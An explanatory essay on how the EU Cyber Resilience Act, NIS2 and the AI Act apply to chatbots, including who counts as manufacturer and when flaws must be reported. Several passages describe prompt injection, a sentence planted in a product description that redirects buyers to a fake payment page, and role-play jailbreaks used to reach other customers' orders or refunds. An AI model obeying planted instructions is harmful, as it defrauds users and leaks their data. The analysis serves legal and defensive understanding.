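# How European vulnerability handling law applies to AI chatbots

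## Chatbots, their flaws and the three European laws

A chatbot is a service or program that answers users in ordinary language using a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude directly, or come across them on the website of a shop, bank or town hall. Chatbots have security flaws, as all software does, and they can also give false or harmful answers when nobody has attacked them.

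Three European laws are relevant to these problems. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security rules for digital products, and since 11 September 2026 it has required their makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The NIS2 Directive (2022) puts security and reporting duties on larger organisations in listed sectors. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems and models and has its own incident reporting rules. None of the three is specific to chatbots, and a chatbot is usually the work of several companies, so it matters a good deal who built which part.

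### How a chatbot is put together

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a furniture shop's website where her sofa is. The application, which is the program behind the chat window, receives the question and puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the customer cannot see, and might tell the model to discuss only furniture and orders. The application may also add extracts from the shop's catalogue or delivery terms. It then sends everything to the model as a single text. The model returns either an answer or a request, in an agreed format, to use a tool such as the delivery database. If the model returns a request, the application looks up the order, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When the model returns an answer, the application displays it, perhaps after a filter has checked it.

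The model only produces text; the application does the looking up, sending and refunding. The shop's instructions, the customer's words and the catalogue extracts all reach the model in the same stream, separated by markers. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but no mechanism enforces that priority.

Different parties control different parts of the chatbot. The company that trained the model chose the training data, decided what the model should refuse and can replace it with a newer version. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its numerical parameters, whoever runs it can also retrain it, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded. A software vendor typically writes the application and drafts the system prompt, which the shop then adapts. A cloud company runs the machines. The shop owns the order database and decides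 what the chatbot may do, such as issue refunds. The chatbot also reads text the shop did not write, including product descriptions from suppliers and reviews from the public. The chatbot carries the shop's name and customers complain to the shop, but the shop can often change little beyond the prompt and the data.

Different companies also control different safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists safeguards against sexual images of people who have not consented, including data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, filters and abuse detection. Only the model's developer can clean the training data, but the vendor or the shop can rewrite the prompt or add a filter. A company that discovers a fault in its chatbot may therefore have to ask another company to fix it.

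### A bug, a model flaw and a behavioural failure

An ordinary software bug is an error in the code around the model. For example, the vendor's code might check whether an order number exists but not whose order it is, so anyone who changes a digit can see a stranger's address. A programmer can find the faulty line, add the missing check and write a test to confirm that the fix works.

A model flaw is a weakness in a language model's behaviour that an attacker can use. For example, an attacker might break into a supplier's account and add a sentence to a sofa's description, telling any chatbot that reads it to send buyers to a different payment page. When a customer asks about the sofa, the application passes the description to the model, and the model follows the planted sentence. Engineers call this prompt injection. The application's code may contain no error, and the model has no faulty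 line to correct because its behaviour arises from billions of parameters. The model's developer can train it to resist such sentences, which makes attacks succeed less often but seldom stops them altogether. The vendor can also stop the chatbot from displaying outside links.

A behavioural failure is harmful or false output that no attacker caused. For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a sofa after six weeks, and the chatbot says yes, although the shop only accepts returns within thirty days.

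The legal classification of a flaw depends partly on whether an attacker is involved. Article 3 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. Neither definition distinguishes between code and model. Prompt injection fits the definition of a vulnerability fairly well, provided that the model is part of a product covered by the Act. A literal reader could object that the Act defines software as computer code, while a model consists mostly of numbers, but the definition of a vulnerability covers the whole product. The wrong answer about returns involves no malicious actor, so it cannot be an actively exploited vulnerability, however much it costs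 the customer. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems go further. The 2026 regulation describes them as addressing both unpredictable model behaviour and attacks by third parties, which it lists as separate risks.

Real faults can be hard to classify. If a chatbot shows a customer someone else's address, the cause may be a missing check, a planted instruction or a model that confused two orders in a long conversation. These causes look the same to the customer, and only a record of what passed between the application and the model can show which one is responsible. A fault can also change category. A chatbot that invents web addresses has a behavioural failure, which becomes a model flaw once somebody registers one of those addresses and puts a fake payment page there.

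### Vulnerability handling, from custom to duty

Security engineers had a routine for handling flaws long before legislators took an interest. A finder, often an independent researcher, reports the flaw to the maker. The maker's engineers reproduce it on a copy of the system, which confirms the report and shows how much damage an attacker could do. They write a fix, distribute it as an update and publish a description of the flaw so that users know why they should install the update. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and both wait for the fix before publishing, because a public description of an unfixed flaw helps attackers before it helps anyone else. But a slow maker could use this secrecy to do nothing, so many finders set a deadline, commonly ninety days, and publish when it runs out.

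Before the Cyber Resilience Act, no general European law obliged makers of digital products to take part in vulnerability handling. In the Act's opening recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, the European Union noted that its existing cybersecurity laws did not directly set mandatory security requirements for such products. It also criticised widespread vulnerabilities and insufficient, inconsistent security updates.

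The Act makes each step of the routine compulsory, in eight requirements that the European Union placed in Part II of Annex I:

- To receive reports, manufacturers must provide a contact address, and they must adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
- To know what they are dealing with, they must document vulnerabilities and components, including in a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the parts inside the product), and test the product's security regularly.
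- They must remedy vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risk, and keep security updates separate from new features where that is technically feasible.
- Updates must travel by a secure route and, except by agreement with a business customer for a tailor-made product, cost nothing.
- Once an update is available, manufacturers must publish what the flaw was, how severe it was and what users should do. They may wait until users have had the chance to install the update if they consider earlier publication too risky.

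A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component made by someone else must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and must address it in its own product. Reporting to the authorities is a separate duty and a bigger change from customary practice. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting says manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, and submit fuller reports later. The warning goes to a CSIRT, a national computer security incident response team.

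The Act does less for people who find vulnerabilities than for manufacturers' customers. Its recitals acknowledge that researchers who look for vulnerabilities risk criminal and civil liability in some member states, but only encourage governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them. The recitals also state that manufacturers should be able to pay finders through bug bounty programmes, but the Act does not require such programmes.

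Several steps of this routine are difficult to apply to model flaws. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next ten attempts, and engineers have to measure how often it succeeds in order to reproduce it. A vendor that accesses a model over the internet cannot patch it. Retraining changes the model's behaviour in general, which makes it difficult to separate a security update from a change of function, so the words "where technically feasible" may matter a lot here.

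### What each law attaches to

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a "product with digital elements", which means hardware or software together with its remote data processing. Processing counts as remote data processing if it happens at a distance, uses software that the manufacturer designed or had designed, and is needed for one of the product's functions. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, whether or not users pay. According to examples in the recitals, the Act covers a phone app and the maker's online service that the app depends on, but not a website that supports no such product. The Act could therefore cover the furniture shop's chatbot in the shop's app but not on its website.

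NIS2 applies to organisations. It requires "essential" and "important" entities to manage the risks to their networks and information systems and to report significant incidents, meaning those that seriously affect their services. Cloud computing companies, including those that offer software as a service, are covered if they are at least medium-sized, which in EU terms starts at around fifty staff. NIS2 treats a chatbot like any other system that a covered organisation runs or buys. The furniture shop has no duties under NIS2 because the directive does not list its trade, but the cloud company that hosts the chatbot very probably has some. Because NIS2 is a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which differ.

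The AI Act covers AI systems and the models inside them. A provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in its work, as the shop does. Duties depend on how a system is used and are heaviest for those the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some that sort job applicants. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind on which most chatbots run, have a separate set of duties. A chatbot that answers questions about sofas is not high-risk, and the main duty is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

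One attack can therefore concern several companies under different laws. In the planted payment page example, the vendor would have to consider the Cyber Resilience Act if the chatbot is part of its product. The cloud company would consider NIS2 if the attack disrupted its service, and the model's developer would consider the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The duties start at different times, and legislators moved several of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. The table gives the position in December 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act dates come from its Articles 69 and 71, the AI Act dates from its Articles 111 and 113 as amended, and the NIS2 date from its Article 41.

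| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2 | Security and reporting duties under national law (many member states passed their laws late) |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | First prohibited practices; measures for staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
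| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | General start date, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
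| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | All remaining duties, including vulnerability handling |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

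The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws, but it will not require them to have a process for fixing flaws until fifteen months after the reporting duty began. The reporting duty also covers all products within the Act's scope that reached the market before 11 December 2027, while the other duties apply to such a product only if its maker substantially modifies it from that date on. A chatbot app released in 2025 and never substantially modified could therefore remain subject only to the reporting duty. Few chatbots may stay unchanged for long, though, because their makers often replace the underlying model.

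### What the evidence can show

The articles and annexes of the three laws bind everyone they address. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. This matters here because the Act's clearest examples about apps and websites are in its recitals.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a set of frequently asked questions on the Cyber Resilience Act in December 2025, a draft of fuller guidance in March 2026 and the final version on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The notice accompanying the final version, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu,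 states that the guidance changes no obligations or dates and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In practice the guidance will have more influence than "non-binding" suggests. Jones Day, another law firm, expects in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the national authorities that police the market and the bodies that assess products will use the guidance to interpret the law consistently. A manufacturer that follows it has a good argument in a dispute, though a court may still disagree. The questions and answers are less settled than the guidance. The Commission describes them as a living document, and the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*, a community site that reproduces them, had reached version 1.4 by 4 September 2026.

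Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give firmer protection. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed such a standard, authorities presume that a product which meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard for the Act appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out generic principles, and more than thirty others are in preparation. The Commission's examples of products covered include door locks, routers, browsers and password managers, but not chatbots.

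Facts about chatbots themselves come from security tests, recorded cases, business surveys and cost estimates. A security test can establish that a flaw exists and how often an attack succeeded against a particular model in a particular month, but its figures become outdated as quickly as the models do. It cannot establish whether the flaw legally counts as a vulnerability. Recorded cases prove that a kind of harm happens outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because companies rarely publicise their failures. Business surveys record what managers report about their firms. Cost estimates are only as reliable as their assumptions about staff time and product numbers.

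Rulings would settle more than any of these, but there has hardly been time for one on a chatbot under the Cyber Resilience Act. The reporting duty was less than three months old in early December 2026, and the Court of Justice usually takes well over a year to answer a question referred by a national court. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun. NIS2 has applied for longer, but its supervisors examine an organisation's security as a whole, and their decisions need not mention a chatbot even where one played a part.

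Tribunals and regulators have ruled on chatbots under other laws. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, five million euros for breaching EU data protection law. Neither decision was based on a security flaw, so whether a weakness in a language model is a "vulnerability" still depends on the wording of the Act.

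## Which chatbots count as products under the Cyber Resilience Act

A weakness in a chatbot can be a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act only if it is in a product with digital elements. The Act has no category for chatbots, so whether one is covered depends on whether users install anything, who wrote the software on the server, and whether the supplier acts commercially. The same language model can therefore be part of a covered product for one user but not for another.

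### The test in the Act

The Act applies to products with digital elements on the EU market whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network (Article 2(1)). These products include finished hardware and software, along with their remote data processing, and components that companies market separately (Article 3(1)). The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code (Article 3(4)).

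Nearly every chatbot has the data connection that the Act requires. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance says the connection must carry information that a source deliberately encodes and a destination can decode, which excludes bare signals but not text sent to a server. A model that runs entirely on a laptop would normally qualify too, because people foreseeably connect their laptops to the internet.

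The Act also excludes chatbots that are not on the market. A product is on the market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. Recital 15 lists several signs of commercial activity besides charging a price, such as using the software to earn money from other services, or requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chatbot app that steers people towards a paid subscription is probably commercial, but a free app that a town hall gives residents with no such purpose may not be. A chatbot that a public body develops solely for its own use is not on the market.

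The Act exempts some products, such as medical devices and vehicle systems covered by the EU's type-approval rules, because other EU laws govern their security. A chatbot built into a car's dashboard may therefore be exempt even though the same chatbot in a smart speaker is not.

Recital 12 applies the definition of remote data processing to cloud services. Online functions that let people control their smart home devices remotely meet that definition. The recital excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, as well as websites that do not support a product.

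### Installed software and visited websites

Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, document C(2026) 5252, whether a chatbot counts as a product depends on where the software runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the Act applies to software that a supplier provides to a user and that the user obtains and operates on their own side. Software that runs elsewhere and is "merely accessed by the user" is not a product "on that basis alone", according to the final text as quoted by another law firm, Lewis Silkin.

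The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear. It contained much the same list of product types but did not follow it with the sentence about software that users merely access. Another passage treated remote access like downloading, as an act that creates a new copy of the software for the user. A company with a browser-only chatbot could have concluded that it was placing a product on the market. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had raised concerns during the consultation and welcomed the revisions for clarifying the Act's scope, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

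The Commission excluded websites even though it knew, as Lewis Silkin's quotations show, that a modern website sends code to the visitor's device, where the browser runs it, so the distinction is not purely technical. Addleshaw Goddard adds that progressive web apps, which are websites that a phone can keep on its home screen and open like an app, are also excluded unless they support a product. Browser extensions are covered, and so are apps that a developer builds with web technology but packages for installation. A chatbot company can put practically the same chat window into any of these forms, and its legal position depends on which one it chooses.

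No court has tested this reading. The European Commission's separate *FAQs on the CRA* carry even less weight, because they include a notice that they do not represent its official position. The guidance's examples do not settle the matter for chatbots either. The worked cases on remote processing in cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* concern a mobile banking app, a thermostat, an e-reader, a factory robot and a mobile network, so for now anyone classifying a chatbot has to reason by analogy. In 2026, the Commission and its expert group discussed guidance on how the CRA interacts with the AI Act, and Orrick wrote in September that such guidance may follow.

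### When the server belongs to the product

On the phone, a typical chatbot app only displays text, records speech and stores a login, while a server does the rest. Whether the Act covers the language model therefore depends mostly on whether the server's work counts as remote data processing under Article 3(2). The definition has three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and the software for it is designed by or for the manufacturer.

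It is usually clear whether a chatbot's processing happens "at a distance". According to Orrick, it normally does when it takes place outside the user's environment or the operational environment of the organisation concerned. Processing in a model vendor's data centre meets this test. If the chatbot runs on a server in a customer's own building, the processing is probably not at a distance, but the customer has then obtained the software and runs it, so the software is itself an installed product.

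A server can count as part of a product if the product would lose any function without it, as the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK points out in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). Suppose a word processor has a chatbot panel that summarises documents. Without the chatbot's server, people could still write letters but would lose the summaries, so the server is part of the word processor if the same company developed both. Being able to summarise documents by hand does not automatically change this. If customers can subscribe to the chatbot separately, it may be a product of its own, since Orrick reports that the guidance treats separately available modules as standalone products.

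The condition about design depends much more on who developed the software than on who owns the machines. A manufacturer's own application remains part of the product when it runs on rented cloud servers. Recital 11 also includes software that others, such as contractors, develop on the manufacturer's behalf. But a service that a third party designed for customers in general, such as online storage, is normally not part of the product. SCHUTZWERK adds that the manufacturer must still assess such a service as a dependency that affects security.

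Some of the systems a manufacturer runs are not part of its product. Orrick's list of excluded internal systems contains staff and customer databases and the automated pipelines that build and test software. By analogy, the machines that train a vendor's next model would be outside the product, while those that run the current model for app users would be part of it. Commentators disagree about update servers. Orrick excludes the infrastructure that distributes security updates, but SCHUTZWERK thinks an update service run by the manufacturer is probably part of the product. A cautious manufacturer would include it, since an attacker who controls the update channel can replace the app.

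A model vendor might argue, on weak grounds, that its model is outside the product in the same way as a bank's ledger. *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Remote Data Processing Solutions* (Sorena AI, 2026), a compliance guide to the March draft, covers the banking example, in which the interface that serves the banking app belongs to the product and the bank's separate ledger systems do not. The vendor could say that its model is also a separate system, with the app as one of many customers. But a ledger records accounts whether or not anyone opens the app, while the model generates a new answer to each question, and people install a chatbot to get those answers.

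### Five forms of chatbot

The table applies the test to five common forms. It assumes a commercial supplier and no exemption for medical devices, vehicles or the like.

| Form | Does the Act cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that people use only in a browser | No, unless it supports a product such as a toy or an installed app | The software runs remotely and users merely access it; a website is not itself a product |
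| Model vendor's own phone or desktop app | Yes, very probably including the model on the vendor's servers | Users install the app, the vendor developed the remote software, and the app cannot answer without it |
| Small developer's app that calls a rented model | Yes for the app and the developer's own server software, but probably not for the model | Another company designed the model service, and not on the developer's behalf |
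| Downloadable open-weight model | Uncertain, and often no | Weights alone may not be computer code, and free open-source software that its publisher does not monetise is not on the market |
| Chatbot inside a toy or home assistant | Yes, usually as an "important" product; the remote parts follow the same rules as for apps | The device and the software it needs form one product, and Annex III lists both kinds of device |

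For the vendor's own app, the test in Article 3(2) is who designed the software that does the processing. The vendor plainly wrote or commissioned the program that loads the model, feeds it the conversation and returns the answer. Arguing that a language model is not really "software" would not help the vendor much, because the program uses the model to process the conversation and it would be artificial to treat the two separately.

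Whether the model's processing is part of a small developer's product depends on how the developer obtains the model. If the app sends questions to a model company's standard service, recital 12 suggests that the processing is excluded. The server program that adds the system prompt and forwards the question is still included, because it is the developer's own work. If the developer instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, the whole server application is the developer's, with the model as one component, and the processing probably falls inside the product. Two apps could therefore be treated differently even if they look identical to users and rely on the same weights. Customised models are harder to classify. If a developer pays the model company to retrain a model on the developer's own examples, it is not obvious whether the result was developed "under the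 responsibility" of the developer or remains a standard service with unusual settings.

The furniture shop from the previous section has an app, which is a product if the shop markets it under its own name. If an agency built the chatbot's server software specially for the shop, that software is part of the product. If the shop subscribes to a vendor's standard chatbot and displays it in the app, the vendor's servers are probably not part of the product.

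A rented model might fall under the Act because of its client library, a small package of code that developers build into an app so that it can call the model. Model companies commonly publish these libraries, and developers obtain and run them. The Act covers components that companies market separately, and the library can do nothing useful without the model company's servers. Companies often give the libraries away as open-source software, but Orrick reports that free software can count as on the market when it monetises another service, and the library's purpose is to sell access to the model. Read literally, the Act would then treat the rented model as remote data processing for the model company's own library, with the model company as manufacturer. A regulator might well reject this reading, because it would turn almost any online service with a client library into a product, which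 recital 12 seems meant to prevent.

Toys and home assistants more clearly count as products. In its March draft, the Commission gives the example of a fitness wearable and the phone app that displays its measurements, which form a single product even though the owner downloads the app separately. A talking toy and its companion app would also form a single product. Annex III lists "important" products, which face stricter assessment before sale. These include smart home general purpose virtual assistants and internet-connected toys with social interactive features such as speaking or filming. A doll that chats with children fits the toy category well.

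Adding a chatbot to a household device does not by itself make the device an important product. A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features without which it would not serve its purpose. For example, cyberresilienceact.eu notes that a smartphone contains an operating system but is not one. Similarly, a refrigerator that answers questions about recipes still has the core functionality of a refrigerator. A general chatbot app that can also switch on the lights is probably not a smart home assistant, although that could change if its maker promotes it as one, since Orrick lists promotional material among the evidence of core functionality. Annex III also lists browsers, so a chatbot that a browser's maker builds into it is part of an important product, while a chatbot used in a browser tab is outside the Act.

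### One model, covered in an app but not in a browser

Suppose a model vendor offers the same chatbot as a phone app and as a website, both using the same model on the same machines. An attacker discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page makes the model reveal parts of a conversation. The flaw affects both versions, but only the app is a product with digital elements, because recital 11 brings remote processing into scope only to the extent that a product needs it.

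The difference matters less in this case because the vendor has to deal with the flaw in the app anyway, and if it retrains or replaces the shared model, visitors to the website also benefit. The difference also matters less for a small developer who rents the model. Although the model isn't part of the developer's product, it is part of the vendor's app, and the vendor is the one who can fix it.

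Oddly, a competitor with the same flaw has no duties under the Act if it offers its chatbot only in a browser. If a company sells only access to a model and leaves its customers to build the apps, the model may not be part of any product, unless regulators accept the argument about client libraries. A small firm could also avoid the duties cheaply by replacing its app with a progressive web app that has the same icon and chat window. Large vendors are less likely to do this because they would lose their place in the app stores.

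There are still good reasons for the line. Once people have installed a program, each copy may stay insecure for years if its maker stops updating it, whereas the operator of a website can fix it for everybody at once. The Act also relies on the conformity assessments and CE marks of European product law, which assume that an identifiable version enters the market on a particular date. To fit downloads into this system, the Commission's March draft had to treat the manufacturer as having made a "virtually infinite number of copies" of a program at the moment of release. A website that its operator changes several times a day would be even harder to fit. And NIS2 already applies to larger cloud companies, so covering every service under both laws would make them demonstrate the security of the same servers twice.

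DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies, pressed for a narrow approach. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), it asked the Commission to state explicitly that cloud solutions are not products with digital elements, and to include remote processing only where it is essential to a product's functions and the product's manufacturer developed it. In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), it complained that manufacturers still did not know how much of their cloud would be in scope. The final guidance clearly excludes pure online services, but remote processing can also be in scope if losing it would disable only a minor function of the product.

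The case against distinguishing a device with a server from a mere website starts with the Act's own purpose. Under recital 11, manufacturers should secure products in their entirety, whether processing happens on the user's device or remotely. The distinction makes sense for a thermostat, because the device controls the heating. For a chatbot, it depends on the software on the user's device, which is the least important part of the system because the flaw, the private conversation and the fix are all on the server. NIS2 only partly fills the gap, because it generally excludes small companies and regulates organisations rather than the flaws in what they sell.

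The Commission's reading, which excludes browser-only chatbots, fits the Act's present wording better. Recital 12 excludes websites unless they support a product, and Article 3(1) covers remote processing only as part of a product. The objections to this reading are strong arguments for changing the Act to include these chatbots, but the European Union wrote the current definition with connected devices and their apps in mind.

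### Whether model weights are computer code

Open-weight models raise a different problem because people download them and run them on their own machines. The download is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers that a neural network acquires in training. Article 3(4) requires software to consist of computer code. In the March draft, the European Commission explained that this generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which someone writes in a programming language and a computer then compiles or interprets.

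Model weights are neither instructions that a processor executes nor text that someone wrote in a programming language. A separate program, the inference engine, reads them and multiplies them by numbers that represent the user's text. Recital 17 also lends some support to a narrow reading of "software". It refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that the two are different, and the definition of open-source software that follows mentions only software.

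A broader reading also has support. The weights determine what the program does far more than the engine does, and one engine can run thousands of different models. Recital 8 describes the Act's requirements as technology-neutral, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that would exempt a program's behaviour because it came from training rather than a programmer. Article 12 contains rules for products that are also high-risk AI systems, so legislators clearly expected the Act to apply to AI. Article 12 is only limited support for the broader reading, though, because an AI system normally also includes an engine and an interface, which nobody doubts are code.

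Much depends on what the download contains. Some publishers combine the weights and the engine in a single program that starts with a double click, which is software under any interpretation. Some older file formats for weights can also carry executable instructions, a known security risk. Other programs install a chat window first and fetch the weights when the user opens it. The draft treats printer drivers as part of the printer, even though customers download them later, because the printer cannot print without them. Weights that a chat program needs in order to chat should be part of the program for the same reason.

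The only case in doubt is a file of model weights on its own, which is how many open-weight models are released. If the file is data, its publisher is not a manufacturer under the Act, even if the publisher charges for it. The first company to combine the file with software that runs it and sell the result would then be responsible for the whole product.

### When open-weight models count as open-source software

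If a court decided that weights are software, many publishers would seek the Act's lighter treatment of free and open-source software. Article 3(48) defines this as software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets everyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. "Open-weight" is a looser term, and many open-weight models may not meet this definition.

The licence is the easier condition to check. Some publishers use standard open-source licences, which grant all these rights, while others add restrictions. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, so it does not give the rights to everyone. According to Orrick, "openly shared" also means available to the public, so a model that a company releases only to paying customers or approved researchers would not qualify.

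The "source code" of a model is harder to define. Publishers of open-weight models usually release the weights and the code for running them, but withhold the training data and often the training code. The weights are arguably the source, because engineers modify a model by retraining them and can do so without the original data. The weights also arguably resemble a compiled program, which people can run and alter but cannot rebuild. The AI Act avoids this difficulty because its exemption for open-source models, in Article 53(2), requires providers to publish the parameters, including the weights, and information about the model's architecture and use. The Cyber Resilience Act has no equivalent wording, so a model could be open-source under one law and not under the other.

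A model that meets the definition must also be non-commercial to escape the full duties. According to recital 18, free software that its publisher does not monetise is not on the market, regardless of who paid for its development. But many companies that publish open-weight models also sell access to the same models on their own servers. Orrick's account of the guidance contains two rules that support different conclusions about these models. A "community version", a free version almost identical to the company's paid one, is not on the market. But free software may be on the market if its publisher uses it to monetise another product or service.

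Which rule applies probably depends on how the free model relates to the paid service. If anyone can download the weights and use them indefinitely without dealing with the company again, the model looks like a community version, and the paid service is an alternative for people who do not want to run the model themselves. If the download works only with an account on the paid service, or mainly serves to bring customers to it, the publisher looks like a manufacturer. Orrick reports that offering paid support or training does not change the classification. SCHUTZWERK warns companies not to assume that the Act is irrelevant to them because their community edition is free.

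A company that offers both a free and a paid version of open-source software has the duties of an open-source software steward for the free one. Recital 19 describes stewards as legal persons that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. Article 24 requires them to have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but the Act exempts them from administrative fines. An individual who publishes a free model has no duties. A website that only hosts other people's models has none either, because under recital 20 hosting on an open repository does not in itself make a product available on the market.

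The steward rules suit a foundation that maintains a program for years better than they suit a laboratory that releases a model and starts work on the next one. If the laboratory publishes no corrections and answers no reports, it probably doesn't provide "sustained support", and it may be neither a manufacturer nor a steward. But hosting the files or steering further development could count as support, and many laboratories do one or the other.

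A company that builds a free model into something it sells cannot rely on the original publisher's status. It is the manufacturer of the finished product and must choose its components with care, although Orrick notes that it does not become responsible for the model's own compliance with the Act. A company that retrains an open-weight model and markets the result under its own name cannot rely on the publisher's status either. It must work out again whether its version is software, whether it is open-source and whether the company is making money from it.

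## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires when a chatbot has a security flaw

Suppose the Act covers a furniture shop's chatbot app and the server software behind it, and somebody finds a flaw. The manufacturer has to work out whether it must report the flaw to the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, that has depended mainly on whether an attacker has already used the flaw. The manufacturer must also decide how to deal with the flaw, which the Act will regulate from 11 December 2027. Both decisions depend on definitions that suit errors in code better than the behaviour of a language model.

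### Three definitions tried on three flaws

Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions", and "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission.

An ordinary bug is easy to classify. If a shop's app is missing a check, so that any user can read a stranger's address by changing an order number, the flaw is exploitable. Active exploitation begins when somebody collects addresses on purpose, and the manufacturer can prove it from the server's records. A customer who mistypes her order number and sees someone else's order has not actively exploited the flaw, because she is not a malicious actor.

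Prompt injection is also a weakness that outsiders can exploit, though it does not work every time. If a planted sentence succeeded once in fifty attempts, an attacker who reached ten thousand shoppers would still succeed about two hundred times, so a low success rate does not make the flaw impractical to exploit. What the chatbot can do matters more. If it cannot display outside links, see private data or use tools, the planted sentence may produce nothing worse than an odd answer.

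The hardest case is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its rules in her own session, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. Whether a jailbreak reveals a vulnerability depends on the meaning of "cyber threat", which the Act takes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That definition includes any potential event or action that could harm information systems, their users or "other persons". Read literally, it could cover harm to someone defrauded with a message that a jailbroken chatbot helped to write. But the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements mostly concern a product's data and functions, and showing the user text that the model's rules forbid damages neither. A jailbreak that gives access to something the app was protecting, such as another customer's order or the power to grant refunds, fits the definition much better.

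### Whose permission is missing

The Act does not define "system owner", and a chatbot runs on systems with different owners. The user owns the phone, a cloud company usually owns the server, and the shop owns the order database. The missing definition hardly matters for prompt injection, because none of these owners gave the attacker permission. A shopper who asks a chatbot to read a product page has not agreed to let the page's author give the chatbot instructions.

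Whether a jailbreak counts as active exploitation depends partly on permission. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own laptop owns the system and needs no one else's permission to jailbreak it. If she uses a chatbot on a vendor's server, the terms of use usually forbid bypassing the safeguards. The definition also requires a malicious actor, and she may only be curious. But some users do want help with fraud, and if each of their successful jailbreaks counted, a vendor with millions of users might have to file early warnings constantly.

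The Act's recitals support a narrower reading. They describe active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people and results from a malicious actor's use of a flaw. On that reading, a jailbreak is reportable if it extracts somebody else's data, but not if it only produces forbidden text that nobody but the requester sees. This is probably the better interpretation, though no court has confirmed it.

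Good-faith research does not trigger the reporting duty either, according to the summary of the Commission's answers in Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations*. A researcher who plants a sentence on her own web page and asks a chatbot to read it has found a vulnerability, but nobody has exploited it maliciously. This holds even if she tested the vendor's live server without permission, because the definition of active exploitation requires both malice and a lack of permission.

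### What the handling duties mean for a model

Part II of Annex I sets out the vulnerability handling duties that apply from December 2027. The first is to document vulnerabilities and components, including in a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. For a chatbot, these dependencies would include the inference engine and the code libraries that connect it to tools. A careful manufacturer would also record the model's exact version, even though it is unclear whether weights are software. The version is harder to track when the model is rented, because model companies sometimes replace a model without changing the service's name. The system prompt and the list of tools are also worth recording, because changing either can create or remove a flaw.

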